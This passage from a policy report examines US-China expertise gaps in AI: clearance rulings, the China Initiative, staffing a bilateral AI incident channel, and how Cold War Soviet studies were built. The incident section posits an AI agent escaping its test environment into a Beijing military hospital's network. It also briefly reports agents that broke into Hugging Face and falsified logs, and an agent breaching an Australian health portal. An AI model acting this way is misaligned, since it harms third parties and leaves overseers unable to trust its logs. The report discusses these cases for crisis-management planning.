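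Some of the decline in undergraduates must have other causes, since the 2020 order applies only to graduate students and researchers. Families may find the cost too high, worry about safety, or prefer universities in Hong Kong, Singapore or Britain. The numbers may well fall further. Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* reports a proposal to charge colleges up to $100,000 for each foreign student they recommend for practical training, which would make an American degree less attractive to students who hope to work in the United States afterwards.

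### What the imbalance means

There were about 32 Chinese students in the United States for every American studying in China in 2018/19, and about 159 in 2023/24. Leaving out Chinese graduates on practical training lowers the 2023/24 ratio to about 123, and a broader count of Americans would lower it further. The gap in experience is probably wider than either ratio indicates, because most of the Chinese students stay for years to complete a degree, while most of the Americans go home within weeks or months.

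China therefore has far more people who know the United States first-hand than the United States has who know China. Some of them work on AI safety. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the Tsinghua scientists who joined the international dialogues, both earned doctorates in the United States and worked there for years. It is much harder to find an American computer scientist of similar standing who has spent even two years at a Chinese university or company.

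American analysts also need first-hand experience of the other country more than Chinese analysts do, yet fewer of them have lived there. Someone in Beijing can read American court filings, watch congressional hearings and follow officials' arguments in newspapers. The Chinese government publishes much less about how it makes decisions, so outsiders have to learn more from people.

But a large number of students doesn't guarantee good judgement in government. A doctoral student in engineering can spend five years in an Illinois laboratory without learning how Congress passes a budget. Chinese graduates who do understand American politics may not reach Xi, or may not dare to contradict him. Relations also worsened in the late 2010s, when far more students were going in each direction than now. If first-hand knowledge prevents misreading, it does so through the few people who advise decision-makers,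 and student numbers are a poor measure of what those people know.

Many Chinese students also never take their knowledge of the United States back to China. A CSET study found that about 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States in early 2017. These people read Chinese, understand the technology and often have classmates in Chinese laboratories, so the United States has more potential dual specialists than the study-abroad figures suggest. Companies and universities already employ them, but the government can use far fewer because, with rare exceptions, only citizens can see classified information. Those who become citizens may still face long checks on their relatives in China.

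## The security case for limiting contact with China, and what the limits cost

The government has a reason for those long checks on relatives in China. Chinese intelligence officers have recruited both an American who studied in Shanghai and a Chinese student in Chicago, and at least one engineer has stolen AI secrets from an American company. But the precautions also keep out some of the people the government needs in order to understand China.

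### Recruitment and theft

The best-known American case is that of Glenn Duffie Shriver, a student from Michigan who spent a year at a university in Shanghai. He returned there after graduating and in 2004 answered an advertisement for someone to write a paper on US-China relations. The people who paid him $120 for it worked for Chinese intelligence. They befriended him, urged him to apply for US government jobs and paid him about $70,000 in all. Shriver twice failed the State Department's entrance exam, then applied to the CIA and lied about these contacts during its screening. He pleaded guilty in 2010 and received a four-year prison sentence.

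Shriver never got into the CIA, so the screening worked. But his case shows why investigators ask about a student's friends in China. It began with an ordinary writing job, and the Chinese intelligence officers were interested in the information he might have access to years later. USCET acknowledges that Chinese agents have approached American students and recruited a few, but reports that incidents affecting American students and scholars in China are extremely rare. The risk that any one student will become a spy is tiny, but the government has to take it seriously because a single agent inside the CIA could do enormous damage.

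Chinese intelligence has also used students in the United States. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago in 2013 to study electrical engineering. He gave a Chinese intelligence officer background reports on eight people, most of whom worked for defence contractors, and later joined the US Army Reserve. A jury convicted him in 2022. The clearest case in AI involves an employee, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China.

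AI research needs more protection than research on history or politics because a foreign military can copy and use its results. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and whoever copies the file gets the model's abilities without paying to train it. The same model may be useful to both a hospital and a weapons programme. In September 2025 the House of Representatives' committee on China identified about 1,400 recent papers that had both Pentagon funding and Chinese co-authors. More than half involved institutions linked to China's defence industry. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) opposes broad limits on Chinese students but accepts that theft and illicit transfer are real and justify tighter controls in sensitive fields.

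These cases support strict protection of model files, chip designs and unpublished methods. They give less support for limiting research that scientists intend to publish, which China can read anyway, or for discouraging Americans from studying Chinese politics.

### How a clearance decision treats China

US clearance guidelines do not bar people who have studied or lived in China. The current version took effect in June 2017, and the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints it. Officials assess 13 areas of a person's life, including debts, drug use and criminal conduct. Two of the 13 matter most for China specialists.

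"Foreign influence" covers contacts, money or property abroad that could divide someone's loyalties or give a foreign government a way to apply pressure. A friend in China counts if the friendship raises this risk, and officials may consider whether the country spies on Americans. An applicant can answer this concern by showing, for example, that the contacts are casual and infrequent, or that ties to the United States are much stronger. "Foreign preference" covers acts that favour another country, such as taking a job in its government. In either case, officials judge the whole person, but they must resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant.

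The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals decides disputed security clearances for employees of defence contractors. Its ruling in *ISCR Case No. 12-04461* (2016) concerned a US-born policy analyst who had lived in China from 2003 to 2010, taken a master's degree there, accepted $8,700 in Chinese government scholarships and known an officer in the Chinese army. The judge granted the clearance. The scholarships were open to any foreign student and came with no obligations, and the analyst had no relatives in China.

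The office also approved a US-born linguist in *ISCR Case No. 09-04073* (2010). He had taught in China for several years and still exchanged occasional emails with people there, and one of his former tutors belonged to the Communist Party. Three years before the hearing, a woman he met in a bookshop café asked whether he had a clearance. He reported the question to his company's security manager, as Shriver should have done when the people befriending him began suggesting government jobs.

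Family ties are much harder to overcome. In *ISCR Case No. 03-24867* (2005), the judge described a university laboratory employee as dedicated and capable but refused him a clearance. His wife was a Chinese citizen who travelled to China for her academic work, and her parents and siblings were Chinese too. The judge in *ISCR Case No. 20-01188* (2022) also refused a clearance because of a spouse's family in China. The applicant in *ISCR Case No. 11-05102* (2012) satisfied the judge about foreign preference but lost on foreign influence because of contacts in China.

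So the rules do not bar people who have studied in China from government careers, but the common belief that they do contains some truth. 80,000 Hours reports a claim that even a visit might exclude someone from some Western government jobs. It also cites Helen Toner of CSET, who has suggested more cautiously that a long stay, or close and continuing contact with Chinese citizens, could make a clearance harder to get. The rulings fit Toner's view better. Applicants also hear advice that is stricter than the rules. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, has published an article advising students to avoid "hostile countries" and any programme that a foreign government pays for. The analyst who lived in China had also taken part in such a programme, and he still got his clearance.

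A bigger problem for China specialists is that the guidelines favor people who have lost touch with their contacts in China. The analyst's case was strong partly because he had not communicated with anyone living in China since 2010. The judge noted that the office's appeal board treats contact once a month as frequent. Someone who calls a friend at a Chinese AI laboratory every month to ask about its safety team would be better informed than the analyst but would have more foreign contact to explain.

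### Gaps in the record and long waits

Time abroad causes a separate problem, even in a friendly country. William Henderson, a former clearance investigator who now advises applicants, describes it in ClearanceJobs' *SEAD 4's Deviation Rule* (2026). Investigators have to check how a person has lived, usually over the past five years, but they generally can't investigate in other countries. If they can't find out anything about six months or more of that period, the agency can clear the person only by making a formal exception. In 2025 several native-born Americans who wanted government jobs in AI policy or safety asked Henderson for help. They had spent four or five years in Britain, most recently at Oxford, and he doubted that any agency would make an exception for such a long gap.

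Applicants can reduce the gap by naming Americans who knew them abroad and have since come home. This is presumably harder after a stay in China, now that so few Americans study there. Young applicants have an advantage because the check covers less of their past. For someone aged 20 to 23, it goes back only to the 18th birthday, and for a teenager it covers two years.

No agency seems to publish how often it refuses clearances to people who have studied in China, or how much longer they wait than other applicants. Individual rulings give only a rough idea of the delays. The policy analyst applied in January 2011, the government set out its concerns in February 2016, and the judge approved him that November, almost six years after he applied. The applicant in *ISCR Case No. 20-03202* (2022) waited three years and four months for a refusal. Disputed cases like these are probably much slower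 than average, but routine approvals and abandoned applications leave no public ruling.

A graduate with another job offer could reasonably avoid China just because of the possible wait, even if she expected to be approved. USCET found that agencies that rely on people with China experience have trouble recruiting, partly because applicants worry about delay. The policy analyst's contractor employed him throughout his wait, but a government office that needs someone to read secret reports may not be able to hold a post open for years.

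### Laboratory rules for historians

A presidential memorandum of January 2021 told federal agencies to require research security programmes at universities and other institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. The programmes cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. Florida went further in 2023 with a law that restricts agreements between its public universities and institutions in China and six other countries.

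The federal rules are meant mainly for science and engineering, but administrators told USCET that stricter security now affects every discipline. A university can more easily apply one policy to all travel to China than decide whether each trip is sensitive. A political scientist who wants to interview officials in Beijing may therefore need the same approvals as an engineer who works on advanced chips, although she has nothing comparable that could be stolen. Some of this caution is still justified because it protects the people she interviews, who could get into trouble for talking to her.

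AI policy research is hard to classify under such rules. It is a social science, but a researcher who studies how Chinese companies test their models may want to visit laboratories and discuss technical methods. An administrator has good reason to scrutinize a travel request that mentions both AI and China.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage. It soon investigated university scientists, often over whether they had disclosed their links to Chinese institutions to the government when applying for research money. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against about two dozen.

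Some of the charges led to convictions. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his links to a university in Wuhan. Other charges failed, including those against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which prosecutors dropped a year after his arrest in January 2021. Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that investigators had found little if any evidence of stolen trade secrets. The Justice Department ended the Initiative in February 2022, citing a perception that it unfairly painted people of Chinese origin as disloyal, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*.

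Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about working with people in China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The most common reason was fear of legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid grants. Yet 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

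These percentages probably overstate the fear. The researchers had no list of all Chinese-born scientists to sample at random, and they warn that people whom the Initiative had upset were more likely to respond. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Chen's arrest, and collected answers while his case was collapsing. They also had no similar survey from before 2018 for comparison. Respondents had reasons for fear besides the Initiative, since 65% blamed anti-Asian violence for feeling unsafe, almost as many as the 67% who blamed government investigations. A separate survey led from Arizona found that the crackdown had affected whether 42% of scientists of Chinese descent planned to stay, according to Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance*.

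The same researchers used the addresses on published papers to estimate how many scientists with Chinese surnames had actually moved abroad after starting their careers in the United States. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* reports 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% rise after the Initiative began. By 2021, about two-thirds of those who left went to mainland China or Hong Kong. However, departures were already rising before 2018, and China was offering returning scientists money and prestige. The Initiative probably sped up departures, but most Chinese-born scientists stayed.

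A study of medical research comes closer to measuring the damage. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, began asking universities about scientists with undisclosed foreign support, mostly from China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared about 35,000 American scientists who had earlier worked with colleagues in China with 78,000 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the group with Chinese partners published about 2% less than expected based on the comparison group, and its papers received about 10% fewer citations. The gap appeared in 2019, so the pandemic can't have started it, though China's later travel restrictions may have widened it. The study covers the life sciences, and there seems to be no similar estimate for AI.

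### The China specialists of the 1950s

The United States had lost some of its best China specialists to security investigations once before. During the Second World War, a small group of American diplomats in China reported that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government was corrupt and weak, and that the Communists might well win a civil war. Several spoke fluent Chinese, and two, John Service and John Paton Davies, had grown up in China as the sons of missionaries. After the Communist victory in 1949, Senator Joseph McCarthy and others accused the diplomats of helping to cause it.

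Service had given copies of some of his reports to a magazine editor in 1945. The FBI arrested him, but a grand jury refused to indict him, and State Department boards cleared him several times. But in December 1951 a review board found "reasonable doubt" about his loyalty, and the department fired him. The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the department had broken its own rules. Service got his job back, but the department sent him to Liverpool. Edmund Clubb, who had headed the China office, won his appeal and retired in 1952 rather than accept a minor post. John Carter Vincent retired under pressure in 1953. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles dismissed Davies in 1954 for poor judgement, after nine investigations had failed to show him disloyal.

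Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the escalation in Vietnam, wrote in his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*, that without men like Davies, Service and Vincent he had badly misread China's aims and taken its fierce language as proof that it wanted to dominate the region. He also said that Washington had underestimated how far nationalism drove the Vietnamese Communists. James Thomson, a China scholar who had worked on Asia policy under Kennedy and Johnson, had made a similar argument about the absence of these men in *The Atlantic* in 1968, during the war.

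McNamara had an obvious motive to blame missing advisers, and he had received good advice from others. In 1963 Paul Kattenburg, a State Department specialist on Vietnam, suggested to senior officials that the United States consider leaving. In June 1964 CIA analysts told Johnson that losing South Vietnam and Laos would probably not bring down the rest of South-East Asia quickly. George Ball, the State Department's second-ranking official, argued repeatedly against sending more troops. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts concluded in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that presidents generally understood how poor the prospects were and continued because they thought defeat would be worse. The China specialists made mistakes too. Service's wartime reports were too hopeful about how democratic and friendly to the United States the Communists would be.

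Still, the purge probably made decisions on Vietnam worse, though more through fear than through lost knowledge. It is much less likely that Service or Davies could have talked Johnson out of the war. Johnson remembered how Republicans had attacked Truman over China and expected the same if he lost Vietnam. Thomson thought the remaining Asia officials had learned to be cautious. Tong Zhao describes similar caution among China's nuclear experts today, who keep quiet when they disagree with Xi.

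### Meeting the limits twice

Someone who wants joint expertise faces security limits on both subjects. Ties to China are restricted, yet learning how Chinese officials think usually means living there and keeping friends there. Access to advanced AI is also restricted, and some of the best evidence about its dangers is secret. The US government tests AI models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting, and its benchmark for cyber abilities is classified. A historian of China can do most of her work without a clearance, but a specialist in both subjects who lacks one has to judge AI's risks from what companies and agencies choose to publish.

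A security clearance makes it harder to stay current on China, because people who hold one generally have to get approval for private trips abroad and report close relationships with foreigners. It is therefore easier to live in China first and learn about classified AI testing later, but people who do so have to explain their years in China when they apply for a clearance.

A student training in both fields might also spend four years abroad that American clearance investigators can hardly check, three studying AI policy at Oxford and one in Beijing. If she then worked at a Chinese AI company, she would learn things that few Americans know. But 80,000 Hours warns that a job at Z.ai, Huawei or SenseTime, all of which are under US trade restrictions, could make it harder to get a clearance later or to join sensitive projects with American partners.

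The second limit can affect Chinese citizens even if they never apply for a government job. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Since 2020, Britain has also vetted Chinese students who want to do postgraduate work in AI. Beijing has restrictions too, and more than six months of study abroad may disqualify a Chinese applicant from some police posts.

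Becoming an American citizen frees a Chinese-born engineer from the export controls that apply to foreign nationals, but having family in China can still make it harder to get a security clearance. An engineer whose parents live in Shanghai could have more trouble getting one than a policy analyst who spent seven years in China but has no relatives there.

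## Whether one person needs both kinds of knowledge or a team can supply them

A government that struggles to get security clearances for people who know both China and AI could instead pair a cleared AI specialist with a cleared China specialist. Most institutions already work this way. This works less well when a mistake doesn't clearly belong to either field and each specialist assumes the other has checked for it.

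CNN described a similar mistake in 2026, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That spring an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about a Chinese ship's cargo. The resulting report wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air, and troops were preparing to board the ship in the Middle East, when a closer review uncovered the chatbot's error. An analyst who knew how readily chatbots make things up would probably have checked the cargo first. But the review still stopped the operation, and teams are good at providing that kind of check.

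### Two answers to the question

People who favour dual specialists argue that a specialist can't ask for information she doesn't know she needs. For example, an AI engineer might leave a detail out of a report because it has no technical importance, and the China specialist who would have found it alarming would never hear of it. Hiring more engineers or more China specialists doesn't solve this.

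The argument for teams starts from how long it takes to learn either subject well. Someone who wanted real depth in both might spend 88 weeks on Mandarin, two years on a master's degree, a year on research in China and five years on a doctorate in machine learning:

1.7 + 2 + 1 + 5 = 9.7 years

A person with both kinds of knowledge would have to keep both up to date. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) gives some reason to think this is hardest in a fast-moving field. It studies mathematicians before and after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which brought many Soviet results to the West. Generalists did better in slow-moving areas, but specialists gained the advantage where the pace picked up, because they knew enough to use the new work. AI moves faster than most of mathematics ever has, so the result for the faster areas is probably the more relevant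 one.

The ten-year figure assumes full depth in both fields, but joint expertise requires only working knowledge. Most dual specialists know one field much better than the other. Jeffrey Ding reads Chinese sources on AI for a living, yet when Wiblin and Harris interviewed him in 2020, he said his father, a software engineer, was the person to ask about computer science.

Scott Singer told Frazier and colleagues that people often ask the Oxford China Policy Lab whether it matters more to have one person fluent in both subjects or people who each know one and are in contact with each other. "The answer is probably both," he said. He didn't say how many of each are needed, or which tasks require one arrangement rather than the other.

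A person with both kinds of knowledge would also need colleagues with the power to act. The officials who understand model testing mostly lack that power, which Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap". Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, uses the same phrase for a wider gap in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, where she says much of the best knowledge is outside government, in companies, universities and safety groups. A team is therefore unavoidable, and the useful question is which parts of its work need someone who understands both subjects.

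### One incident from start to finish

Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason to use the new incident channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Suppose an agent being tested by an American company leaves the test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Beijing. The company's logs list the network's owner as "301 Hospital".

The company's engineers first have to notice the agent, stop it and work out what it touched. For this they need to know the model and the company's own network, while knowledge of China adds almost nothing. There should be several of these engineers, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs.

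Having both kinds of knowledge in one person matters a great deal when judging how serious the incident is. The engineers might find that the agent read a staff directory, changed nothing and left, and then mark the incident as minor. A China specialist would be alarmed to see the name 301 Hospital, because it is the main hospital of the Chinese armed forces and treats the country's top leaders. Beijing could see the break-in as an attempt to steal Xi's medical records. But the China specialist couldn't tell whether the agent could have reached those records, or how far to trust the logs.

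A dual specialist could put these facts together in a minute. Two specialists could do it too, but only if the engineers' report reaches the China specialist, and a report marked "minor" may not. As a simple precaution, engineers could check a list of sensitive Chinese institutions. This would give them a little of the benefit of joint expertise, though only in cases that somebody foresaw.

Officials would next have to decide whether to tell Beijing. By Triolo's description, the break-in alone would be reason enough. Kyle Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which this agent did not cause. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, count only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, though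 their design also includes routine exchanges in which a smaller event could come up. Under two of these three tests, then, Washington could stay silent about a break-in at the hospital that treats Xi, and if Beijing found it first, it would take the silence as a sign of guilt. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

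A real case suggests the message would be hard to write. After its agent breached the Australian health portal, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. The American company might truthfully say the same about 301 Hospital, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it. An engineer has to say which evidence would support the claim and how much of it the company can share without exposing the model. A China specialist has to judge whether Beijing would take an unsupported denial as an insult.

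Translation adds its own risks. English uses "agent" for both an AI agent and a spy, while Chinese has separate words, *zhinengti* and *tegong*. A competent translator would not confuse them in a full paragraph, but the mistake is easier to imagine in a one-line alert saying that an American agent had entered a military hospital. One person who knows both languages and something about AI could write the alert in both, and a second person should translate the Chinese back into English as a check.

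Diplomats sometimes leave wording vague on purpose. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American ambassador wrote that his country was "very sorry", Chinese state media used a phrase closer to a formal apology, and Beijing released the 24 American crew members. Vague wording about blame could also help after an incident involving an AI agent, but it would be dangerous to be vague about whether the agent was still running. A diplomat might be vague about both unless an engineer explained the difference.

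Beijing may not reply. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the Hainan collision and after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Calls on the defence ministries' line require 48 hours' notice. An AI specialist might take silence as hostility, while a China specialist would consider that officials might be waiting for instructions. If Beijing does reply and demands the agent's complete logs, the China specialist can judge whether this is an opening position, and the AI specialist can explain what the logs would reveal. Two specialists working side by side could probably handle this as well as one person with both kinds of knowledge.

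Advising the president is different because there may be very little time. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai. They say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Suppose the AI specialist concludes from the logs that it was an accident, and the China specialist says that Beijing will never believe it. Someone has to combine those two judgments into one piece of advice and say how much confidence to place in it. That person needs to know enough to question both specialists, but doesn't need to be able to do either job. A dual specialist would help most here and when the engineers first grade the incident.

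### Staffing the channel

Dual specialists alone could not staff the channel. A week has 168 hours, so a desk staffed around the clock needs 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time staff, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. One American desk would therefore need at least half as many people as Singer counted outside government across the United States and its allies.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead the American team, with technical support from CAISI, the centre that tests AI models. They compare this to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where a State Department official is the director and a senior military officer is the deputy. China could pair its Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration. Such a team depends on both agencies, and CAISI has had trouble keeping its leaders. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's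 new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.

A military incident would need different people. A 2024 hotline proposal in Lawfare describes a scenario in which an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea and Washington might want to tell the Chinese military that the system's actions were unintended. Jiang wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents, while Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments tend to cut military contacts when relations worsen.

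Each country's delegation also needs a mix of political and technical expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that the Geneva talks of 2024 drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society attributes the problem to a lack of technical expertise in both delegations, and describes the American team as generalists. The disagreement is partly about what "technical" means. The two leading Americans worked on technology policy, but neither ran an organisation that tested models. MacCarthy and Schonander want each government to pair senior officials with technical experts from its main agencies, which would help whichever account is right.

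### How well mixed teams perform

Psychologists have studied the problem of the missing hospital detail for forty years. In a typical experiment, a small group has to choose the best of several options. Some facts go to everyone and others to only one member, so the group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies. Groups whose members each held part of the information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all of it. They also spent much more time on facts everyone already knew than on facts only one member had.

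Groups with full information resemble a team of dual specialists, so these studies are the best evidence that dividing knowledge makes a team perform worse. They probably overstate the effect for governments, because most participants were students who had just met and had no special roles. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum found in 1995 that groups shared more of the information only one member had when everyone knew who the expert on each subject was. An AI specialist and a China specialist would normally know this about each other.

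Some invented numbers show how much depends on sharing. Suppose that judging an incident correctly takes one clue from each field. A specialist spots the clue in her own field 90% of the time. A dual specialist, who knows each field less well, spots each clue 80% of the time. Let *c* be the chance that two specialists who have each spotted their clue put them together. Then:

one dual specialist: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

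two specialists: 0.9 × 0.9 × *c* = 0.81*c*

The pair does better only if *c*, the chance that they connect their clues, is above about 0.79. Below that, the connections they miss outweigh their greater depth.

Practice and planning seem to make a team more likely to combine its experts' knowledge. Woolley and colleagues (2008), in *Bringing in the Experts*, asked about forty four-person teams to work out a mock terrorist plot from scattered evidence. Teams with the right experts did best when they also planned how to combine their work. Without the planning, having experts made the teams' results worse. Surgery offers evidence from real work under time pressure. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied 108 hospitals for American veterans, 74 of which had trained surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses to brief one another and speak up about problems. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% a year in those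 hospitals and by 7% in the other 34. The researchers did not assign the training at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

Mixing professions does little by itself to improve a team's performance. Bell and colleagues (2011) pooled earlier studies of workplace teams and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between the variety of members' professional backgrounds and team performance, which would account for around 1% of the variation in performance. How widely a team is spread across institutions can matter more than how many disciplines it covers. Cummings and Kiesler (2005) looked at 62 American research projects and found that those spread over more universities were worse coordinated and produced less, while those that covered more disciplines did as well as the rest. A channel that keeps its diplomats at the State Department and its AI staff at CAISI could have the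 same problems.

The closest comparison of one versatile person with a team is Taylor and Greve's *Superman or the Fantastic Four?* (2006), which studied American comic books and used collectors' prices to measure success. Teams generally did better than people working alone, but a creator who had worked in many genres did better than a team whose members had the same range between them. Making comic books is very different from handling a diplomatic crisis, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison in intelligence or foreign policy.

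Overall, the evidence favours a team that has rehearsed together and includes at least one person who understands both fields. This would require far fewer such people than staffing every desk with them. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular meetings of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity staff from both countries, and a joint review after each incident. The reviews could show which details did not get from one specialist to another.

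### Organisations that combine the skills

The Oxford China Policy Lab researches the global risks of US-China rivalry. Singer said that it takes people who mostly have strong China backgrounds, gives them basic training in the newest AI and connects them with policymakers and other experts. Its part-time fellowship lasts three months, according to the listing *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab*. That is too short to teach someone to test a model, but it may be long enough for a China specialist to learn what to ask an engineer.

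The lab's published results are mostly advice. In *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more*, Hogg writes that staff briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders in a year, and that Britain's Parliament published evidence from the lab. This shows that officials want to hear from such people, but not whether the advice improved the officials' decisions. The lab invited applications for a 2026 group of fellows, so it was presumably still training people that year.

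Translation projects let AI specialists read Chinese documents without learning Chinese. DigiChina began at the think tank New America in 2017, when its contributors translated China's national AI plan, and later moved to Stanford. It has since translated Chinese laws and draft rules on data and AI, often with commentary on what kind of document each one is. CSET has published hundreds of translations and builds databases of Chinese research. Ding, who worked with CSET, said in 2020 that CSET was trying to automate much of the work, so that a researcher who had read everything available in English could request a particular Chinese text.

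Ding's newsletter, *ChinAI*, depends much more on one person's judgement. He started it in 2018 to publish weekly translations of Chinese writing on AI, including articles by journalists and engineers that a government translator might never look at. Software can now translate almost any of these texts, but somebody still has to know which ones are worth reading.

CSET was active in 2026, when Lohn testified for it before Congress's China commission. *ChinAI* was still coming out in 2025. It is harder to confirm that *ChinAI* or DigiChina was publishing regularly by late 2026.

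The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may be the closest thing to a practised mixed team spanning both countries. The head of its American delegation said in January 2025 that it had held 11 rounds with consistent teams (Brookings, 2025). Sisson and Jiang both take part. In September 2026, Jiang proposed, among other things, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both governments could use the phrase while giving their machines very different amounts of autonomy.

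## How Soviet and China specialists were trained during the Cold War

In March 1946, the US government employed about two dozen experts on the Soviet Union. Two years later, the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had 38 Soviet analysts, only 12 of whom spoke any Russian. These figures come from the historian David Engerman's *How Philip Mosely helped Soviet Studies moderate American policy*. His book *Know Your Enemy* (2009) is the main history of how universities, foundations and the government then built a profession of Soviet specialists. From 1959, the Ford Foundation paid for a similar effort on China. Some of these specialists also learned about nuclear weapons, which makes them the nearest precedent for people who know both China and AI.

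### The Russian institutes at Columbia and Harvard

The training of Soviet specialists during the Cold War built partly on work done in the Second World War. The Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, hired scholars from many subjects and organised them by region. Geroid Robinson, a Columbia historian, ran its Soviet division and expanded it from three scholars to sixty. When Columbia opened its Russian Institute in 1946, he became its first director and recruited colleagues with similar wartime experience. They taught what became known as area studies, which combines a region's language, history and politics.

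The course took two years. Students did half their coursework at the institute and half at the university's new School of International Affairs, according to Chen's *To Make World Culture Our Own* (2020), a Columbia undergraduate thesis that draws on foundation archives. At the institute, each student took two courses in a main discipline and four in others, so an economist might also study Soviet law and literature. The first class had 30 students. One of them recalls taking a drawing class on Friday nights to escape the strain, in the Columbia Center for Oral History Research's *In a house that no longer stands* (2018).

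The Rockefeller Foundation had given the institute $762,000 by 1950, and the Carnegie Corporation, another large foundation, added $100,000 between 1947 and 1951. The institute trained nearly 170 students between 1946 and 1953, according to the Wilson Center's *The Origins of Russian Research Centers in America in the 1940s*. So:

$862,000 ÷ 170 ≈ $5,100 per student

That is about $54,000 in 2020 prices. The full cost was higher, because this figure leaves out Columbia's own spending, later grants and the government benefits that paid for many veterans' studies.

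The institute's first students graduated in 1948. Chen found that 40% of those who graduated between 1948 and 1952 went into government, mostly to the State Department, the CIA, military intelligence or the Voice of America. If the same share held for all 170 graduates, the institute supplied the government with about 68 people. That is few for a superpower, but nearly three times the number of Soviet experts the government had in 1946.

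Graduates took much longer to reach senior positions. Marshall Shulman, a member of the first class, joined Paul Doty's talks with Soviet scientists on missile defence in the 1960s. He became the secretary of state's main adviser on the Soviet Union in 1977, almost thirty years after he graduated.

Robinson wanted a second institute, partly because Columbia could not meet the demand and partly because he feared that people would call Columbia's institute communist if it stood alone. Harvard opened its Russian Research Center in 1948 with Carnegie money. The Harvard Crimson's *Carnegie Funds Go To Russian Center* (1951) reports a grant of $750,000 for five more years of work. The centre did more research and less teaching than Columbia's institute, and its first two directors were an anthropologist and a historian of Europe. Merle Fainsod, who took over in 1959, was the first real Russia specialist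 to run it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Studying the Enigmas of the Soviet* (1959).

Harvard's best-known project began in 1950, when Americans could hardly do research in the Soviet Union. The US Air Force paid the centre about $1 million to study Soviet society by interviewing people who had left. Harvard sent 20 interviewers to Munich, where they spoke to nearly 1,900 former Soviet citizens, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Where the Volga Meets the Charles*. The researchers concluded that the Soviet Union was a stable industrial society whose citizens took pride in its strength and liked its welfare system. The interviewees had refused to go home and were probably more hostile to the Soviet government than people who had stayed, so their approval of its schools and medical care was fairly strong evidence that Soviet citizens liked these services.

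This was unwelcome news for Americans who hoped the Soviet population would greet an invading army as liberators. Engerman argues that such work made specialists a moderating force in the early 1950s, when American rhetoric was at its most confrontational. After a review in 1953, the Eisenhower administration largely gave up the idea of forcing Soviet power out of Eastern Europe, but the danger of nuclear war was a strong enough reason even without the interviews.

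### Title VI

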